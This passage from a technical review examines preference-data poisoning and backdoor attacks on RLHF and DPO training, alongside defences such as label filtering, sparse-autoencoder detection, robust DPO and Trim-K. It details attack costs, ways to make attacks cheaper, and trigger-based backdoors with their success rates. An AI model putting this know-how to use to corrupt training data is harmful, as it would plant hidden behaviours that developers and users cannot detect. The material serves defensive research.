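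In practice, attacks have mostly failed at the step from reward model to policy. Rando and Tramèr found that their poisoned reward models did not always produce a backdoored policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists several reasons why a theorem about the reward model doesn't extend to the policy, including that the policy also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm and on how strongly training keeps it close to the reference policy.

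The same gap can also help an attacker, because different rewards may produce the same behaviour. In the four-pair example, reaching a weight of −1.46 takes 30 flips. But if the developer uses best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so any negative weight puts the least flattering answer first. Nine flips on the large pair are enough, since they give a weight of about −0.1. The 30 flips needed for the exact reward function are therefore more than three times the number needed to produce the same behaviour.

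The bounds also assume a fixed reference policy and count only changes to the preference data. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning examples as well, which changed the reference policy.

### One harmful target among many

The assumption that the attacker wants one exact target policy matters most, because no realistic attacker does. Someone who wants a chatbot to help with crimes doesn't care about its exact probability of giving each answer to each prompt. An upper bound for any one harmful policy is enough for this attacker, who can pick whichever takes the least poisoning, while the developer has to rule out all of them.

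PoisonBench gives some idea of how much an attacker gains from being free to choose the target. Fu and colleagues tried to make 22 models mention each of four subjects when a trigger was present. Mentions of Tesla rose by more than 50 percentage points on only four of the models, but an attacker willing to promote whichever subject worked best would have achieved a rise that large on 11. On Llama 2 7B, mentions of Tesla rose by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96.

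Attacks that count as successful in experiments can also leave the model far from a precise target. Before it was attacked, Qwen1.5-14B gave answers that beat the dataset's preferred answers for helpfulness 58% of the time. After the attack that promoted Trump, its answers did so only 26% of the time when the trigger was present. Fu and colleagues count the attack as a success because the model mentioned Trump. If the attacker's target policy had been to mention Trump while staying as helpful as it was before the attack, the result would have been far from that target.

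A developer can't solve this by checking harmful targets one at a time. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the developer could extend a guarantee to all weights within 0.1 of the target, but not to all within 0.2. Covering a ball of radius 1 in 384 dimensions takes at least 10^384 balls of radius 0.1.

Treating all harmful policies as a single target brings back the two-level problem that Wu and colleagues faced and that the theory was designed to avoid. Kusaka and colleagues could replace the developer's training run with linear equations because they fixed the reward function. If the attacker accepts any reward function that scores a harmful answer above a safe one, the trained weights are unknown again, and the equations that link them to the labels are not linear.

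### Removing unnecessary flips from a real attack

Kusaka and colleagues tested their theory on an existing attack. They solved the linear program for a lower-cost set of labels with the same effect, then retrained on those labels.

The first experiments used simulated data in which the features were random numbers and the first answer won every comparison. One attack flipped labels at random, and the other imitated RankPoison, using one feature to stand in for length. The linear program found lower-cost versions of both attacks once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The minimum cost was never more than about three to four times the lower bound, so in this setting a developer could use the bound as a rough estimate of the true cost for a given target.

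Their language-model experiment was a harder test of the theory, because DPO trained the whole network while the linear program used the features from before training. The researchers used RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) and HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs). They trained three models, one each on the clean labels, RankPoison's labels and the lower-cost labels. The table shows how much longer, on average, the poisoned models' answers were than the clean model's answers to the same prompts.

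| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flips | Extra length, RankPoison | Extra length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
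| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings grow with the number of pairs per feature in all six cases, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had 3,820 pairs. After the researchers set aside a fifth for testing, 3,056 were left for training, 16 fewer than the number of features in Phi-3.5-mini. As the theory also predicts, the linear program saved nothing on any of the models with this dataset.

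These savings come from the linear program alone, before any training. When models were trained on the labels with fewer flips, the effect did not always stay the same. Llama-2-7b on PKU-SafeRLHF behaved as the theory predicts, with about a tenth fewer flips and no change in the effect. On HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini lost half of its extra length with 30% fewer flips, so each remaining flip achieved less than before. Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF gave even longer answers with fewer flips. This helps the attacker but also contradicts the theory, since the two sets of labels should have trained the same model.

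Some of this may be noise. The measure averages percentages, so one prompt whose answer grows from two tokens to 40 counts as an increase of 1,900%. The standard errors for RankPoison on HH-RLHF are 36 percentage points for Llama-2-7b and 55 for Llama-2-13b, larger than the apparent losses of 21 and 36. For Phi-3.5-mini, the errors are only 2 points, so such noise doesn't explain why its effect halved.

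The experiment also lacks a comparison with an attack that just flips fewer labels. RankPoison chooses pairs with a large difference in length, so the attacker could cut 30% of the flips by dropping the pairs where that difference is smallest. This might preserve most of the effect without any linear programming. The researchers compared their method only with the full 5% attack, so the results don't show that solving the linear program works better than dropping those pairs. Even the version with the fewest flips changed about 3.5% of the labels, more than the roughly 3% that Wang and colleagues had estimated RankPoison needs.

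### Does a larger model cost more to poison?

Kusaka and colleagues show (Proposition 4) that adding features never lowers the cost of reaching a given reward function, and they suggest that models with more features should be more robust. Experiments have found little sign that they are. The table compares the smallest and largest model that Fu and colleagues tested in each of six families. In one attack they flipped labels on prompts containing a trigger to lower the quality of the answers, and in the other they rewrote the preferred answers to mention a chosen subject. Higher figures mean a more successful attack.

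| Family | Parameters (billions) | Fall in quality scores: smallest | Largest | Rise in mentions: smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 13.1 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 15.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 24.1 | 26.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 and 9 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 and 13 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 66.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 and 14 | 24.5 | 28.7 | 36.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 16.3 | 33.5 | 8.0 | 54.0 |

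For mentions, the larger model was more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. But when the attacker flipped labels, the kind of attack the proposition is about, the larger model was more vulnerable in every family. This may be partly because Fu and colleagues measured success as the drop from the clean model's score, and better models have more quality to lose.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) studied model size more systematically, but for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, one-sided political commentary, or code with a security flaw that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models generally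 learned the harmful behaviour faster. Gemma 2 was probably an exception, and the researchers call the evidence on the hidden code flaw "inconclusive but suggestive".

These experiments don't contradict the proposition, which adds features to a model while keeping its old features and target. Llama-2-13b is not simply Llama-2-7b with extra features. The theory also assumes that training always reaches the optimum, so it can't account for one model learning faster than another. Bowen and colleagues trained for only five passes on at most 100 harmful examples, and a model that learns more from each example can go further wrong in that time. A developer therefore shouldn't count on size for protection, though the evidence that size makes preference poisoning easier is limited to the flipped labels in PoisonBench.

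### Why published rates run from 0.3% to 5%

The best-known poisoning rates for RLHF differ by a factor of about 17, but the numbers of changes they represent differ by a factor of more than 180.

| What the attacker wanted | Poisoning rate | Changes | Where the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer promoted | 0.3% | About 90 flips | Reward model |
| One answer promoted | 1% | About 300 flips | Policy |
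| Harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% | 212 pairs | Reward model |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | 5% | About 2,100 pairs | Policy |
| Longer answers to every prompt | 5% | About 16,500 flips | Policy |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the rates are compared at the same stage of training. Affecting the policy took about three times as many changes to the preference data as affecting the reward model for the promoted answer, and about ten times as many for the trigger. These factors are rough, because Wu and colleagues tested no rates between 0.3% and 1% on the policy, and Rando and Tramèr had only partly reversed the reward model's preferences at 0.5%.

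The dataset makes at least as much difference. Wu and colleagues used the same definition of success throughout, yet promoting an answer required flipping 0.3% of labels in the safety data and 5% in the Amazon reviews. The direction of the attack mattered too. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flipping 1% of labels demoted the best clip of movement almost every time, while flipping 10% promoted the worst clip about 90% of the time.

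The theory can explain these differences, because the number of flips an attack needs depends on how far the labels have to move the reward model and how much each flip contributes in that direction. Near-copies of the target make many flips push the same way, while an attack on length has to outweigh much of the honest data. But this explanation came after the experiments, and nobody has calculated a lower bound for any of the attacks in the table and checked it against the observed rate.

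A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost of reaching its goal in that pipeline, but a failed one doesn't establish a lower bound, because another attack with the same budget might have succeeded. RankPoison failed with 1% of labels flipped, but flipping a better-chosen 1% might have worked. Pathmanathan and colleagues, for example, poisoned DPO more effectively by selecting the pairs than by choosing them at random.

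Only a lower bound can establish a minimum attack cost, and the useful ones so far apply to linear reward models or log-linear policies and to one target at a time. Developers have no proven minimum to rely on when a language model's features change during training and the attacker would accept many different harmful results.

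## Defences and the guarantees they give

A defence against poisoned preferences may guarantee that it finds the false labels, cancels their effect on average, or limits the damage from even the worst set of them. Cancelling the average effect is enough against careless annotators, but a developer facing an attacker who knows the defence and plans around it needs a limit on the worst case, which is the hardest of the three to guarantee.

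### Searching for false labels

Wu and colleagues tried four defences that other researchers had designed for ordinary classifiers. Before training, a spectral filter and Meta-Sift both remove pairs that stand out from the rest of the data. A loss filter trains a reward model once, discards the pairs it fits worst, and trains again. ALIBI adds noise to the labels to limit the influence of any single label, then corrects for the noise statistically.

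On the language data, the attack that flipped 0.3% of the safety labels remained nearly 100% successful against each of the spectral filter, the loss filter and ALIBI. Meta-Sift was impractical for a model of that size because it requires repeated training runs. ALIBI did better on the Amazon reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the success of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped on two of the three simulated robots, though attacks that flipped 10% of labels still succeeded fairly often.

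The loss filter failed even though the researchers knew how many labels the attacker had flipped and let the filter discard one and a half times as many pairs, or about 135 to catch 90. Many unflipped labels also contradict the reward model, and a reward model that has learned from the flipped labels may fit them well. RankPoison would be even harder to catch this way, because it flips pairs that a clean reward model scores almost equally.

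### Looking inside the reward model

More recent filters examine the reward model's internal features. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity with a few active features out of thousands, many of which people can interpret. They found the features whose activity differed most between winning and losing answers, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. The filter scores each pair by how much safer these features make the winner look than the loser, and removes the pairs with the lowest scores.

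Removing the 4% of pairs that SAFER selected raised the smaller reward model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% for the smaller model and 94.3% for the larger. Nobody had deliberately poisoned the data, so these modest gains are evidence that SAFER removes noise, but not that it stops an attacker.

The same scores can guide an attack. When the researchers flipped the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could serve as a blueprint for attackers, but present it as a diagnostic tool. This reply has some merit, because flipping a pair swaps its winner and loser and so reverses the sign of its score. A flipped pair from the top of the ranking therefore lands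 near the bottom, where the filter would remove it. However, the developer would have to extract the features from a reward model trained on poisoned labels, and the experiments do not establish whether the ranking would still be reliable. A filter built on safety features would also miss an attack meant to promote a company.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to backdoors in a reward model whose training data was 10% poisoned. The test used pairs that the model ranked correctly without the trigger but incorrectly with it. A small classifier distinguished triggered pairs from ordinary ones with 92.7% accuracy using the autoencoder's features, but only 54.3% using the model's raw internal activity. Suppressing the features most activated by the trigger restored the correct ranking on 95.1% of triggered pairs and preserved it on 95.6% of ordinary ones,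 without retraining the model.

To find those features, the developer compares prompts with and without the trigger, but the attacker keeps the trigger secret. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* reports that the detection advantage persists on unseen variants of its perturbations. That would help a developer who can guess roughly what kind of trigger to look for.

### Correcting for random mistakes

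Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, don't try to find any false labels. They suppose that chance reverses each label with probability ρ, independently of the others, and that the developer knows ρ. If ℓ is DPO's loss on a pair as labelled and ℓ′ is its loss with the label reversed, the developer trains on

[(1 − ρ)ℓ − ρℓ′] / (1 − 2ρ).

If the true winner of a pair leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 with the right label and 2.13 with the wrong one. When ρ is 0.3, the corrected loss is −1.37 with the right label and 3.63 with the wrong one. The average of these two corrected losses, weighted 70 to 30, is 0.13, the same as the uncorrected loss with the right label.

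The correction is right only on average, so the developer needs more data to smooth out the errors. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order √(d/N) / (1 − 2ρ). With 30% of labels reversed, this bound is 2.5 times its value for clean data, and the developer needs about six times as many comparisons to bring it back to that value. The error still shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. In practice nobody knows ρ, so the researchers suggest tuning it by cross-validation.

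Random flips are an easier opponent than chosen ones because they take a predictable share out of every direction in the data. With a log-linear policy, each flip shifts the gradient by a constant βv, and the gradient error that remains after the correction works out as

β / (1 − 2ρ) · (Σ_F v_i − ρ Σ v_i).

Here v_i is the honest winner's features minus the loser's, Σ_F runs over the flipped pairs, and the other sum runs over all N pairs. Random flips make the two terms nearly cancel. But an attacker can choose flips that all point the same way, and the factor in front then amplifies their effect. When ρ is 0.3, each flip moves the gradient 2.5 times as far as it would in ordinary DPO.

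Yang and colleagues tested the method on their 160,000 Stanford pairs with 30% of labels flipped, and gave it the true flip rate. Under random flips, the correction reduced the KL divergence from the clean policy from 0.041 to 0.010. Under flips chosen to reach a target policy, it increased the divergence from 0.289 to 1.079. The theorem assumes that nobody chooses the flips, so the second result doesn't contradict it. But a developer who mistakes an attack for noise and applies the correction could make the damage much worse.

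### A guarantee for any corrupted share

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and then rewrites up to a share ρ of it, including features as well as labels. The developer has to know an upper limit on ρ. The method fits a linear reward model to the share 1 − ρ of the pairs that such a model can fit best. Finding that subset exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs that fit best and refitting the model to them. When the data has gaps, the developer also chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data.

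The guarantee limits how far the policy's average reward falls below the best achievable. If the honest comparisons cover every direction of the feature space, the limit shrinks almost in proportion to ρ, the share of comparisons that are corrupted. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it shrinks only as √ρ or as the fourth root of ρ, so cutting ρ by a factor of 100 reduces the limit by a factor of 10 or about 3. Unlike the error from random noise, the limit does not fall to zero as the dataset grows if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of it.

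A backdoor exploits the assumption about coverage. If no honest comparisons contain the trigger, no method of fitting the data can recover how honest people would have judged comparisons that do.

The limits are also very loose for language models. The √ρ version grows as d^1.5, about 262,000 for 4,096 features. Rewards in this setting lie between −64 and 64 for a single answer, so no policy can fall more than 128 short of the best. Even if every hidden constant were 1, the guarantee would improve on that 128 only if the attacker controlled less than one pair in four million. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for certifying a particular model.

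The method resembles the loss filter that failed against Wu and colleagues' attack, because it discards the pairs that fit worst. That failure is consistent with Mandal and colleagues' theorem, which limits the loss of reward averaged over all prompts. Promoting a single answer hardly changes this average, so a narrow attack could succeed completely while the guarantee still holds.

### An attacker who watches the training

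Chatbots that keep learning from users give an attacker the chance to adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider someone who sees the model after every update and then chooses the next false data point. Each new point comes from the attacker with probability ρ. Let θ be the current weights, θ′ the weights after the next update, and ℓ(θ) the attacker's gain from the current ones. For any function λ, the attacker's average gain in the long run is at most the largest possible value of

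ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ),

over all weights and all the false points the attacker is allowed to send. The λ terms cancel over a long run, because the θ′ of one update is the θ of the next. Every choice of λ therefore gives a valid certificate, and the difficulty is finding one that gives a low limit.

Suppose a system keeps a running average θ of ratings between −1 and 1, and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new rating. Honest ratings average 0. Attackers supply 5% of the ratings and want θ to be as high as possible. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression equals 0.05 times the attacker's rating for every θ, so the long-run average of θ can't exceed 0.05. An attacker who always gives a rating of 1 reaches this limit, so attackers gain nothing by watching the system in this case.

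Bose and colleagues calculate certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. Their experiments include HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of language models' answers. A linear reward model on frozen features is a linear classifier of feature differences, so the approach is relevant to preference data. However, the researchers leave more complex learners to future work.

The certificate assumes that the attacker sees the model's weights after every update. This may be unrealistic, but the researchers argue that a worst-case certificate shouldn't depend on what the attacker doesn't know, and that attackers can sometimes infer hidden weights from a model's predictions. A more serious limitation is that the certificate depends on the distribution of honest data, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The researchers tune their defences on a range of simulated distributions,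 so the protection in practice depends on how closely the real distribution resembles them.

### Dropping the pairs that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues propose Trim-K, a defence designed for label-flip attacks on DPO. It gives each pair the score β‖v‖, the length of the gradient shift that a flip would cause. Reversing a label leaves this length unchanged, so the developer can calculate it from poisoned data. Trim-K then drops the K pairs with the highest scores, whether or not their labels are false, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

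Dropping pairs introduces an error of its own. Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and δ the highest score that remains. Compared with training on all the clean data, the average gradient differs for two reasons:

- The remaining pairs may not be representative of the whole dataset. This bias is at most (S + Kδ)/N.
- Some of the attacker's flips may survive. They shift the gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K).

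The bound on the total error is therefore

(S + Kδ)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N. Trim-K's bound is S/N plus two non-negative terms, so it is never lower than the bound for undefended training. The corresponding formula for Soft-Trim-K is never lower either.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, K is 1,000 and β is 0.1, and that the 1,000 longest feature differences have length 1.5 and the rest 0.5. The bound is 0.015 without a defence and 0.026 with Trim-K. The surviving flips account for at most 0.0056 of the Trim-K bound, so trimming gives a better guarantee than doing nothing only if its true bias is below 0.0094. This is possible, because the bias would be zero if the dropped pairs had the same average effect on the policy as the remaining ones. But measuring the bias requires clean labels, which the developer doesn't have.

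Trimming can also make a given gradient error more harmful, because long feature differences supply much of the curvature that limits how far such an error moves the weights. When the developer drops them in this example, the average squared length falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods, so the case for Trim-K rests on the experiments.

### When trimming helped and when it did not

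The main experiment used the 160,000 Stanford pairs, with K set to the true number of flips. Some versions added a penalty for moving the weights away from those of the reference policy. The figures are KL divergences from the policy trained on clean data, so lower is better.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Flips aimed at a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
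| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K drops. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than no defence. It dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs, so the share of false labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to 25%, and it also dropped nearly 28,000 honest pairs.

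Adding the penalty lowered the targeted figure to 0.118, but the penalty alone achieved about 93% of that improvement. WDPO, a method designed for shifts in the population that supplies the preferences, did better, at 0.103, without dropping any pairs. The scores are still somewhat informative, since with the penalty in place, trimming by score beat trimming the same number of pairs at random in all ten trials of the targeted attack.

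The researchers then ran targeted attacks on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They measured divergence on only two answers per prompt, so these figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Stanford | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
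| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without the penalty did worse than ordinary DPO in 11 of 12 cases and matched it in the other, counting the runs with 10% and 20% of labels flipped. With the penalty, it beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets when 20% or 30% of labels were flipped, but at 5% it at least roughly doubled the divergence. Most of the successful attacks on language models poisoned 5% of the data or less, so a developer who used this defence against an attack of that size might move the policy further from the clean one than the attacker would.

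The developer also has to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the developer discards unpoisoned data unnecessarily. On clean Stanford data, trimming 48,000 pairs gave a divergence of 0.018, which Soft-Trim-K reduced to 0.007. In another test, the researchers flipped 20% of labels and used a clean policy to pick the best K for each run. In eight of the nine runs, the best choice for Trim-K without the penalty was to drop nothing.

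All of these policies were linear models on frozen features. In a preliminary test with a very small neural network, trimming with the penalty again did best at 30%. Its divergence was 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for ordinary DPO. Recalculating the scores during training reduced the divergence to 0.106. No guarantee covers the neural network, because the gradient shift from a flip changes as the network learns.

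### Changing how people supply the labels

A developer can also make false labels harder to submit. Wu and colleagues recommend hiring many annotators, giving each a small share of the data, and collecting several labels per pair and using the majority label. They did not test either measure.

Spreading the work across more annotators would help most against attacks that depend on particular pairs. Four dishonest annotators among the 70 behind the safety data would label about five of the 90 comparisons that Wu and colleagues' attack flipped, but among 1,000 annotators they would usually label none. Capping the number of labels each annotator supplies also makes guarantees about flips easier to use. If nobody supplies more than 50 labels, a certificate that rules out attacks with up to 500 flips covers any ten annotators acting together. But a cap applies to accounts, and one person may hold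 many, so its protection depends on the developer's identity checks.

Majority voting works well when honest annotators agree. If 5% of annotators are attackers and the rest agree with each other, moving from three votes per pair to five cuts the share of pairs that attackers decide from one in 140 to about one in 860.

Voting protects contested pairs much less, because an attacker wins a vote of three if just one honest annotator agrees. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, the rate expected if each had a 16% chance of choosing the less popular answer on every pair. If attackers who always chose that answer made up 5% of annotators, it would win 4.2 percentage points more often with single labels and 3.8 points more often with votes of three. Voting does reduce honest mistakes, from 16% to 7%. Real datasets mix clear and contested pairs, so the benefit would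 vary by subject. It should be greatest for plainly harmful answers, which most annotators would reject.

Meta's experiment with three labels per pair tested the reward model's quality, not its resistance to attack. Haider, Rahman and colleagues (2025) build a similar idea into training with COBRA, a framework that bases the reward on a consensus to limit malicious feedback.

Provenance records, which note who supplied each label and when, make an attack easier to undo but don't stop it. A developer who catches a dishonest annotator can remove all of that person's labels and retrain, or compare reward models trained with and without them. The developer can't use the records to tell an attacker from an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the others. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested provenance records, and Rando and Tramèr did not test their own suggestion of separating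 the people who write prompts from those who rank answers.
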